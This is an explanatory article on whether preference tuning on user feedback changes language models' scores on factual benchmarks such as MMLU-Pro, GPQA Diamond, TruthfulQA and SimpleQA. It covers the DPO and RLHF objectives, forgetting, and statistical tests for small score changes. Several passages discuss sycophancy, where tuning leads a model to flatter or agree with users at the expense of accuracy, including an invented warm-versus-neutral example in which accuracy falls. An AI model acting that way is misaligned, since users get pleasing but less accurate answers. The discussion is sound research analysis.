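# Does tuning a language model on user feedback change its scores on fixed factual question sets?

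## Preference tuning, user feedback and fixed question sets

Preference tuning trains a language model further, towards answers that people prefer or that a model of their preferences scores highly. Nearly all widely used chat assistants have gone through it. Developers first collected preferences from paid raters, but they can now also learn from the feedback buttons users press and from what users write when an answer disappoints them. People like answers for many reasons besides their truth, so a model tuned this way could become more pleasant and less accurate. To check for this, researchers usually test the model before and after tuning on a fixed question set, a benchmark whose questions and accepted answers do not change.

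### How developers make a chat model

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. It acquires most of its factual knowledge at this stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, compares a model that has only been pre-trained with one that has gone through those later stages. Given an unfinished sentence about the US president in 2006, Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some notes on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the later training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models have the fact, but the later training results in an answer that is more useful to the user.

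The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same next-token training on example questions with good answers, so that the model learns to reply instead of continuing the text.

Preference tuning then works on whole answers. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the older method, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores any answer by how much people would like it. The chat model writes many answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, trains the chat model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This change is measured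 against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model.

Lambert describes preference tuning as mainly changing a model's style, with a smaller gain in capability. If that is right, preference tuning should barely change factual scores. But he rejects the stronger claim that a model learns nearly everything in pre-training and that later training only selects a format. His main evidence is that models do better on a range of reasoning tests after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. That is a different stage of training, in which a program checks the answers and human preferences aren't used, so the evidence doesn't show what preference tuning alone does to a model's knowledge.

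The extra stages also make the effect of preference tuning harder to measure. On *MMLU-Pro*, a set of some 12,000 exam-style questions, the base model Llama-3-8B scored 35.4% and its Instruct version scored 41.0% (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024). The 5.6-point difference cannot be credited to preference tuning alone, because the Instruct version also went through supervised fine-tuning. An experiment that isolates the effect would compare the model immediately before and after preference tuning.

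### Hired raters and ordinary users

Annotated preferences are comparisons that hired raters or AI judges make by following instructions, outside normal use of the model. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that a smaller contract for this data costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and that buyers expect to discard a good part of the early batches. Raters often mark their preference on a scale of five or eight steps, which developers typically reduce to "better" and "worse" before training. The model can learn from a pair even if both answers are wrong, because the preferred answer only has to be better than the other.

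User feedback comes from people using the product for their own purposes. Some of it is explicit, such as a thumbs up or down under an answer, or a choice between two answers side by side, which ChatGPT has offered some users. Companies may train on such choices or use them only to compare models. Other feedback is implicit, and the developer has to infer it from what the user does next, such as correcting the answer, rewording the request or saying thanks.

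Lambert relays a question from the researcher John Schulman about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. The worry is sycophancy, meaning agreement with or flattery of the user at the expense of accuracy. A developer who hires raters can have different people write the prompts and rate the answers. With user feedback, people rate the answers to their own prompts, and they often ask because they do not know the answer.

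User feedback is easier to see in conversation logs. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined WildChat-1M, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They used GPT-4o to sort every message after the first in each conversation into four kinds.

| Kind of message | Share of user messages | Example, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 27.07% | Twenty themes for a summer camp |
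| New request | 40.40% | After advice on talking to a girl, a request for English lessons |
| Renewed attempt with feedback | 26.51% | Twenty more themes, but creative ones |
| Renewed attempt without feedback | 4.77% | Twenty more again, with no further guidance |
| Praise | 1.25% | Thanks for a comparison of two religions |

Users retry a request with feedback about 21 times as often as they praise an answer. Jin and colleagues attribute the rarity of praise to satisfied users ending the conversation. The imbalance grows as conversations go on, and after the fifth turn, retries with feedback make up 83.15% of user messages. A developer who trains on follow-up messages therefore gets data mostly from people who wanted something else, and little about the answers that worked.

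The 26.51% probably overstates the amount of criticism, because the category is broad. In one of the three examples that Jin and colleagues print, a user asks what wearing a hood means in an imagined world, then asks how its social classes see the practice, which reads like an ordinary follow-up question. In another, a user asks for a 2,000-word essay, then complains that it should have had more than 2,000 words. None of the three examples corrects a fact. Three examples are weak evidence, but the preferences that the same researchers drew from the histories of 5,000 users also concern style, with 84.5% wanting a serious and formal tone and 77.1% wanting a clear structure. Such signals seem more likely to improve the form of a model's answers than to teach it anything about the world.

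### The question sets

Factual question sets come in two formats. In multiple choice, the model picks from a list, as in this item, adapted from a high-school mathematics question in MMLU:

> How many whole numbers are there from 25 to 100, including both ends? (A) 75 (B) 76 (C) 22 (D) 23

The answer is B, and a model that guesses blindly will be right a quarter of the time. In the free-answer format the model has to produce the answer itself. An example from SimpleQA:

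> Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?

The accepted answer is Michio Sugeno, and blind guessing is worth almost nothing.

| Set | Questions | Format | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,908 (14,079 in the test portion) | Four options | Share correct |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | Up to ten options, 9.47 on average | Share correct, after written reasoning |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Four options | Share correct |
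| TruthfulQA | 817 | Free answer or multiple choice | Share of true answers, or probability placed on them |
| TriviaQA | About 95,000 | Free answer | Exact match or overlap of words |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 (1,000 in the Verified version) | Free answer | Correct, incorrect or not attempted |

The scoring method determines whether a change in a model's style will look like a change in its knowledge. For MMLU, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gathered exam and practice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. They estimated that experts would score about 89.8%; the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%. The model writes no explanation. The tester records whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, so a chattier style is unlikely to affect the result.

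To build MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues removed 5,886 MMLU questions that most of eight small models answered correctly, added harder science problems, and used GPT-4-Turbo to write more wrong options. The model being tested writes out its reasoning, and a script then searches the text for a phrase such as "answer is" followed by a letter. If two such searches fail, the script picks an option at random. Tuning could therefore lower a model's score by changing how it lays out its answers, even if its knowledge stayed the same.

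GPQA Diamond covers biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it includes only questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and that the majority of skilled non-experts got wrong. Across the wider GPQA set, those non-experts spent an average of over half an hour per question, with web access. The Diamond set is so small that one question changes a score by half a percentage point.

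TruthfulQA is the question set most relevant to the worry that models learn to please people. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 warned of arthritis. In the free-answer version, human judges or a model trained on their verdicts decide whether each answer is true, and "No comment" counts as true. A model could get full marks by giving that answer every time, so Lin and colleagues also rated how informative the answers were. Their best model was truthful on 58% of questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The multiple-choice version measures how much probability the model assigns to true reference answers compared with false ones. Two papers that report a "TruthfulQA" score may therefore have measured rather different things.

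Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) took the questions in *TriviaQA* from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They designed it as a reading test, with documents to search for the answer, but researchers now commonly use the questions alone to test what a model remembers. Exact-match scoring accepts alternative names from Wikipedia, but it can still mark an answer wrong when the correct name appears inside a long sentence.

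*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, an OpenAI question set that uses a grading model to deal with such sentences. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues kept a question only if a second person independently gave the same answer, and they estimated the remaining error rate at around 3%. The "not attempted" category matters a great deal when comparing models. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%, but Claude left 35.0% unanswered, against GPT-4o's 1.0%. On the questions each model attempted, Claude was more accurate, by 44.5% to 38.0%.

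Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, later cut the set to 1,000 questions. They corrected or dropped faulty answers and thinned out near-duplicates, including 119 questions on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Models could still leave questions unanswered. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Since August 2026 it has told every model to guess. If users dislike "I don't know" and preference tuning teaches a model to guess, its share of correct answers will rise although it knows nothing new.

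### Scores in late 2026

Most of these sets no longer distinguish between the best models. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the set came out. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, or about seven questions wrong. Vals AI, another testing company, has stopped running the set on new models and keeps the old results as an archive on its *GPQA Diamond* page.

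When MMLU-Pro came out in June 2024, GPT-4o had the best score, 72.6%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview has since reached 90.1%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on Artificial Analysis' decision to replace MMLU-Pro in its main index. Leading models' scores on the original MMLU had levelled off at 86% to 87% by mid-2024. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) describes the original MMLU as too easy for the best models and noisy in places. Haas and colleagues considered TriviaQA and TruthfulQA saturated in 2025.

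Models still had room to improve on SimpleQA Verified after they had little left on the other question sets. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1%, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Leading models have probably scored higher since then, but the scores Epoch AI has collected by instructing models to guess are not comparable with the older ones.

Saturation is a limited problem for research on preference tuning. A model that scores 96% cannot gain much, but its score can still fall, and the main concern is that tuning will lower it. Researchers also often tune small open models, whose scores have plenty of room to rise or fall. Jin and colleagues started from one that scored 44.9% on MMLU-Pro. It is less certain whether findings on such a model apply to the leading ones.

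### What there is to find out

Tuning a language model on user feedback may lower its factual scores, since some early work on preference tuning reported an "alignment tax", a loss of ability on general tasks. How much a change of a point or less means depends on the size of the question set. One point is about two questions on GPQA Diamond and about 120 on MMLU-Pro, so a one-point change is weaker evidence on GPQA Diamond. The model may also become fitted to the people who supplied the feedback, so that its gains with them do not carry over to other people or other tasks. A steady score on MMLU-Pro cannot rule this out, because a model could learn to flatter users without losing factual accuracy. To address all three issues together, a study needs live users and factual scores from before and after the tuning, and few studies seem to have both.

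## Why preference tuning can spare or disturb factual answers

Preference tuning can lower a factual score in two ways. Users may approve of some wrong answers, and training then makes those answers more likely. Training can also make the model worse at questions no user rated, by changing weights (the numbers in the network that determine its output) that it needs to answer them. Either effect may be small, and when users catch mistakes, training on their feedback can instead make correct answers more likely.

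### What the training optimises

In its standard form, preference tuning searches for the model with the highest value of

> average reward − β × KL divergence

The reward is a score for each answer, such as the estimated chance that a user will press thumbs up or send a "Love" reaction. The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's. If the tuned model is twice as likely as the reference model to give an answer, that answer contributes ln 2, or 0.69 nats, each time the tuned model writes it. The usual way to estimate the divergence, which Lambert describes, is to sample answers from the tuned model, add up the log-probabilities of their tokens under each model, and take the difference. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

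This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point. The best possible tuned model, π*, gives an answer y the probability

> π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference model, r(y) is the reward, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ideal tuning therefore only reweights answers that the reference model could already give. With β = 0.1, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's gains on it by a factor of about 2.7. Truth does not appear in the formula, and it affects the result only if true answers earn higher rewards.

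DPO aims at the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They then rearrange the solution to express the reward through the two models:

> r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z

Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. Only probabilities that the developer can compute remain. Training adjusts the model π to minimise the following loss over the collected pairs:

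> −log σ( β × log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − β × log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) )

The DPO loss depends on the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected answers, not on how likely either one is. Suppose both start at 10%, and training lowers the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. With β = 0.1, the loss improves from 0.693 to 0.616, although the model now gives the preferred answer half as often. The other 14 points of probability have moved to answers that nobody compared, which may be true or false. Lambert describes a variant of DPO with an extra term that keeps the preferred answer likely in absolute terms.

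### How far a score can move

On a single question, a model's accuracy is the probability that it gives a correct answer. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that two models' probabilities for any event can differ by at most √(KL/2). "The answer is correct" is one such event. The limit survives averaging over a question set, so

> change in accuracy ≤ √(KL / 2)

where KL is now the mean over the questions in the set. A drift of 0.02 nats allows accuracy to move by 10 points. To guarantee a change of no more than one point, the drift has to stay at or below 0.0002 nats, because a limit ten times tighter needs a hundredth of the drift. From 2 nats upwards the inequality permits any change at all.

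These are totals for a whole answer. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same limit token by token, so the one-point guarantee for a 100-token answer allows only 0.000002 nats per token. *TMS* (2026) gives a looser limit, √(2 × KL), which would allow a 20-point change at 0.02 nats.

Actual training causes far more drift than this, usually without the damage that the inequality allows. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained a small Llama model on MMLU questions by reinforcement learning and estimated a KL divergence of 4.1 from its starting point. Its average score on other tasks fell by 0.3 points. Much of a model's drift is in wording, which doesn't affect whether an answer is right. So although a very small drift guarantees that a score is safe, we can't tell from a large drift whether the score has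 changed.

A second difficulty with relying on the KL penalty is that it measures drift on the training prompts, whereas the inequality depends on drift on the benchmark questions. A model that stayed very close to the reference model on training prompts such as requests for birthday poems could move far from it on chemistry questions without increasing the penalty much. Luo and colleagues tested this by training vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on five tasks in turn. At one model size, a penalty on the current task's prompts raised the final average over the five tasks from 48.5% to 52.2%. However, the penalty gave no consistent gain across the three sizes they tried, and the models learned each new task slightly less well.

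A developer can also directly protect the model's performance on other material. For InstructGPT, OpenAI added a term to the training objective that rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary pre-training text. According to Lambert, this term was meant to fix score drops on public language benchmarks.

### An invented example

Training on user approval can raise or lower accuracy, as a made-up example shows. A reference model writes half its answers in a neutral tone and half in a warm one. The neutral answers are right 80% of the time and the warm ones 60%, so overall accuracy is 70%. Users approve of 30% of neutral answers and 45% of warm ones. The reward is the chance of approval, β is 0.1, and training reaches the exact optimum.

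If users never notice errors, right and wrong answers in the same tone earn the same reward. The formula multiplies neutral answers by exp(3), about 20, and warm answers by exp(4.5), about 90, so warm answers grow from 50% to 82% of the total. Warm answers are as accurate as before, but they are less accurate than neutral ones, so overall accuracy falls to 64%.

Now suppose that users notice 10% of errors and withhold approval when they do. Approval of wrong answers drops from 30% to 27% in the neutral tone and from 45% to 40.5% in the warm one. The formula divides these small differences by β and then takes the exponential, so the ratio of right to wrong warm answers grows by a factor of exp(0.45), or 1.57. This raises the accuracy of warm answers from 60% to 70%.

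| | Reference model | Users notice no errors | Users notice 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of warm answers | 50% | 82% | 80% |
| Accuracy of neutral answers | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy of warm answers | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 64% | 73% |
| KL divergence from reference | 0 | 0.22 nats | 0.21 nats |

The model becomes about equally warm in both cases, but the cases differ in whether right answers receive more reward than wrong answers in the same tone. Accuracy breaks even at 70% when users notice about one error in fifteen, and falls if they notice fewer. The KL divergence is almost the same in both cases, so a developer who watched only that could not tell the harmful run from the helpful one. Pinsker's inequality would allow accuracy to change by up to 33 points in either.

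A higher β shrinks both effects. At β = 0.5 the two results are 68.5% and 70.2%.

The rise to 73% also assumes, generously, that the reward reflects whether each particular answer is right. A reward model has to learn this from approvals, and it may learn only that users like warmth. If it gives every warm answer the average approval for warm answers, and does the same for neutral ones, accuracy falls to 64% even though users notice 10% of errors. A real reward model would probably produce an accuracy between these two figures. It would do better on errors it can detect, but those may not be the errors that matter most, since the reward model and the tuned model often have similar gaps in their knowledge.

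The example also assumes that the test resembles normal use. MMLU scores only the answer letter, which leaves no room for warmth, so the effect could be entirely absent from its scores.

### Forgetting and the movement of weights

In the example, accuracy changes only through which answers are selected for the prompts that users rated. Forgetting works differently because a network doesn't store each fact separately, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the calculation behind many others. Researchers have long thought of forgetting as the weights drifting away from values that earlier abilities relied on.

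Luo and colleagues make this idea precise. For small changes, the drift on an earlier task is roughly half the sum, over all weights, of each weight's squared change multiplied by its Fisher information. Fisher information measures how sharply the model's answers on that task respond to the weight. Even a small change to a sensitive weight may therefore do harm, while a large change to one that the earlier task hardly uses should be harmless.

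The remedy, which follows from the formula, penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, on the theory that these are the sensitive ones. With it, the 4-billion-parameter model reached a final average of 67.3% over the five tasks, against 55.9% for the best competing reinforcement-learning method. Protecting an equal number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, so the gain depends on which weights are protected.

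How far a model's weights move during training is a poor guide to how much it forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small image network many times and compared predictors of forgetting. The size of the weight change explained 34% of the variation in forgetting, and the change weighted by Fisher information explained 58%. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, explained 96%. They also examined a report that reinforcement learning changes only a few weights and found that rounding had caused this result. The number format used in training was too coarse to record small updates. With a finer format, the changes were no longer limited to a few weights, and performance stayed the same.

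### Learning from the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers, tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate text from elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that this is because reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the original model.

Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital with "Canberra" 60% of the time, "The capital is Canberra" 20% of the time, and "Sydney" 20% of the time. If training reinforces the model's own correct answers, it gives the short form 75% of the time and the long form 25%, a KL divergence of 0.22 nats from the original. If it instead learns to imitate a dataset that always uses the full sentence, it gives the long form every time, which is 1.61 nats away. Both trained models are always right, but the imitating model has moved about seven times as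 far to copy a style. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct model closest to the original, under conditions that real neural networks meet only approximately.

For their language-model experiments, they trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, to imitation at equal performance on the new task. Scores on six older benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, stayed nearly level after reinforcement learning and fell substantially after imitation. When trained by imitation on the chemistry questions, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off as the 3-billion-parameter model.

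Chen and colleagues found a similar gap with other models and tasks. Their imitation data consisted of correct answers from a larger Llama model. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, on tasks not used in training.

| Model and method | Trained on instruction following | Trained on MMLU | Trained on arithmetic puzzles |
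|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | −27.8 | −38.5 | −36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | −3.4 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, imitation | −5.6 | −14.6 | −29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

The outside tasks include mathematics and two safety tests, so these drops are not purely losses of knowledge. Still, even training on correct answers to MMLU questions lowered one model's score on outside tasks by 38.5 points. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following.

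There are several theories of why training on correct text causes so much forgetting. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes it to tokens in the training text to which the model assigns very low probability while strongly predicting something else. Forgetting nearly vanished when training ignored tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and uncertainty. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple one-token model that fitting the style of correct examples can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), a model that imitates only new data ends up giving no weight to its old behaviour, while mixing in 10% old examples preserves a weight of 10%. Reinforcement learning keeps the old behaviour in that analysis, but partly because its target explicitly includes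 that behaviour.

Training a model on its own answers can still cause forgetting if the answers came from an earlier version of it. Chen and colleagues also had models imitate their own correct answers, sampled once before training began. A small Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost by imitating the larger model. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting. This matters for user feedback because it often concerns answers from an earlier version of the model or from another model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained on logged conversations that contain answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

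One form of self-distillation trains a model to match what it would have written had it already seen the user's next message. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) argues that such a target can be further from the original model than it needs to be for its success rate, and that this extra distance causes more forgetting. The argument assumes that a model forgets more as its KL divergence from the original grows.

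Preference tuning can use a reward model to score fresh answers throughout training, but DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a relative of DPO that also learns from fixed pairs, and found that it caused about as much forgetting as imitation did. They took the wrong answers in those pairs from an outside model. DPO might do less harm with pairs sampled from the model being tuned, and the choice of pairs matters in its own right.

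### How general the finding is

The link between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models than in the small image network. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the image network and 71% in the language-model experiments. Lambert's textbook quotes the 96% figure without mentioning that it comes from the image network. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 across their own runs, or about 27% of the variation. One small Qwen model lost 14 points at a KL divergence of 3, while another version of it lost 6.2 points at 47.8. Part of the disagreement may come from pooling very different tasks, since training on the arithmetic puzzles produced KL values in the hundreds.

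Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve old abilities either. After Luo and colleagues trained a vision-language model on five tasks, its average on eleven outside benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO, and to 44.9% with imitation. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with images, GRPO lowered the score by 11.5 points, although it raised the score on one mathematics set by 8.2. Luo and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found little forgetting because they used old datasets that the models might already have seen. Their own test is also harder, with five unfamiliar tasks in a row. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting once the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

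Average scores can also hide losses on individual questions. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual mathematics and coding problems through training and finds that models stop solving some they had solved earlier, even when they are practising the same kind of task. Replaying earlier data reduces the permanent losses.

A larger limitation of nearly all this evidence is that the rewards came from checking whether answers were correct, which is different from rewarding user approval. Training on a model's own answers may protect its answers to unrelated questions, but if users prefer warm answers to accurate ones, the same training will efficiently move the model to the 64% in the invented example.

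### Lost facts and unspoken facts

When a score falls, the model may have lost the fact, or it may still know the fact but no longer give it in the expected way. Rafailov and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say that a preference-tuned model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers. If tuning works as they intend, it mostly changes which parts of a model's knowledge appear in its answers.

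Shenfeld and colleagues examined their models' internal representations to distinguish lost abilities from changes of format. They compared which random Wikipedia paragraphs the original and tuned models represented as similar. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of similarities, models that did equally well on the new task scored 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after imitation. This suggests that reinforcement learning largely preserved how the model represents text. The evidence about facts is indirect, because a model could keep the same pattern and still get a date wrong, or change the pattern without losing any facts.

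Some of the largest losses look more like a change of habit than a loss of knowledge. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate solutions to arithmetic puzzles, its win rate against GPT-4 in a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. The model had probably begun to treat every request as a puzzle, since two passes through 10,000 puzzles are unlikely to have erased all its knowledge.

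Chen and colleagues also cite earlier studies that recovered lost abilities. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in 2024 that a tuned model can misidentify its task, and that a carefully chosen prompt can restore the old behaviour. Other researchers restored lost abilities with a little retraining. Recovery through a prompt that does not contain the answer is stronger evidence that the knowledge survived, because retraining might teach the fact again.

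A developer can look for the same pattern by testing the same facts in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. If a tuned model still picks the right option from a list but writes a wrong answer without one, it probably retains the fact in some form, though a user who asks the question in ordinary conversation will still get the wrong answer.

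## What a small score change can show

When a tuned model scores half a point below its reference model on a fixed question set, the tuning may have made it less accurate, or the gap may be due to chance in which questions the set includes. A tester who has both models' answers to every question can judge fairly well which explanation is more likely. Researchers usually publish only the two totals, which are rarely enough to tell. Even a difference that is clearly not due to chance may come from how the tuned model presents its answers rather than from which facts it has learned.

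### The error in a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a set as a random draw from a much larger pool that its writers could have used. The aim is to estimate the score the model would get on the whole pool. If the model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

> SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

In about 95% of such draws, the score lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. For the difference between two scores from separate draws, the errors combine:

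> SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Dividing the difference between the two scores by its standard error gives z. By convention, a change is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens in 5% of comparisons between equally accurate models.

Suppose a model scores 62.5% on 12,000 questions before preference tuning and 61.9% afterwards. Each score has a standard error of 0.44 points, so the standard error of the difference is 0.63 points, and z is 0.6 / 0.63, or about 0.96. Two equally accurate models would differ by at least this much about a third of the time, so on this calculation the fall could easily be due to chance.

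### Comparing the answers question by question

That calculation would be right if the two models had sat different exams. In fact they answered the same questions, and a tuned model mostly succeeds and fails on the same ones as its reference model. A paired comparison takes advantage of this. Let b be the number of questions that only the reference model got right, and c the number that only the tuned model got right. All other questions drop out. If tuning left accuracy unchanged, each remaining question is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss, and

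> z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

This is McNemar's test (1947). If the model in the example lost 660 answers and gained 588, z is 72 / √1,248, or about 2.04. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time, so the fall is now significant. The standard error of the difference is √1,248 / 12,000, or 0.29 points, less than half the earlier figure.

The two scores determine b − c, which is 72, but not b + c. In every row below, the score falls from 62.5% to 61.9%.

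| Answers lost | Answers gained | Share of answers that changed | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 1% | 6.36 |
| 660 | 588 | 10% | 2.04 |
| 1,260 | 1,188 | 20% | 1.46 |
| 2,858 | 2,786 | 47% | 0.96 |

The last row reproduces the unpaired result. The unpaired formula in effect assumes that the two models answer the same questions correctly no more often than chance would predict, which is a very poor assumption for a model and its own tuned version. The drop in the example is significant if fewer than about 1,350 answers changed, but papers rarely report that count.

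Much of the recent work on detecting small losses concerns compression, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. A compressed model closely resembles its original, so the statistical problem is the same as for a tuned model. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested compressed models on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.79 points below the original. A paired test, which compares the two models question by question, gives a z of about 4.2, which leaves little doubt that the model got worse. An unpaired test would give a z of about 1.8.

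They also report detecting a fall of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model, but this result is borderline. Their main test gave a p-value of 2.5%, and one of their two alternative tests did not detect the fall. All three were one-sided tests for losses, which halves the p-value when the score has fallen. That is reasonable for compression, which is unlikely to improve a model. Preference tuning might raise a score, so a two-sided test is safer, and it would give a p-value of about 5% for this result.

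Some answers change between runs of the same model. When Kübler and colleagues ran a model again, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. With different software or hardware, 2.4% to 2.8% switched, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer adds numbers. On one of the smaller benchmarks, changing only the hardware moved the score by 0.53 points.

Compression changes many more answers. On MMLU-Pro, with answers generated as text, two compressed versions of the 8B model differed from the original on 15.5% and 20.6% of questions. At 15.5%, a fall of 0.6 points would have a z of only 1.67. Preference tuning is meant to change what a model writes, so it may well switch at least as many answers as compression does.

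A model's total score can therefore stay steady while many of its answers change. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records. The typical share of answers that changed was about five times the typical change in score. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on a 198-question MMLU subject, the compressed model missed 34 questions that the original got right and correctly answered 34 that the original missed.

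### The smallest change a test can detect

A test may miss a real change if the question set is too small. The smallest detectable change is the true difference that a test would find significant 80% of the time:

> smallest detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE of the difference

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance. The 0.84 is included because 80% of normally distributed results are no more than 0.84 standard errors below their average. The table applies this calculation to two separate scores and to a paired comparison in which 10% of answers change.

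| Question set | Questions | Score | Standard error | Smallest detectable change, separate scores | Smallest detectable change, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 66% | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 62% | 0.44 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 37% | 1.69 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 55% | 3.54 | 14.0 | 6.3 |

The last three columns are in percentage points. The MMLU count is from the commonly used release, which has slightly fewer test questions than the original paper reports. The formula somewhat overstates the error for the version of TruthfulQA that gives partial credit according to probabilities. If 20% of answers change instead of 10%, the paired figures rise by about 40%.

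Without pairing, none of these sets can reliably detect a one-point change. With pairing, MMLU and MMLU-Pro can, but TruthfulQA and GPQA Diamond still cannot, by a wide margin. This limitation matters most for TruthfulQA because that set is relevant to sycophancy.

A test with little power can still produce a significant result. In the 12,000-question example, the smallest detectable change is 0.82 points. If the true fall were 0.6 points, a repeat of the test with new questions would give a significant result only about half the time, so two honest studies of the same tuning method could easily get different results.

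When a paper reports only the scores, readers can still roughly estimate the paired standard error without the missing counts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single score. In the example, that is 0.44 points, which gives a z of about 1.4. The rule applies to pairs of different models with similar scores, so it probably overstates the error for a model and its own tuned version.

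Asking each question several times and averaging the results also makes smaller score changes detectable. Averaging reduces the error that comes from a model answering the same question differently on different occasions, but not the error that comes from which questions are in the set. Miller calculates that for a 198-question set, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable change from 13.2 points to 7.5. One variance in that calculation should be 1/12 instead of 1/9, which makes the figures 12.9 and 6.8. He advises against trying to reduce the error by setting the sampling temperature (which controls how much a model's answers vary) to zero, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the error that comes from the choice of questions.

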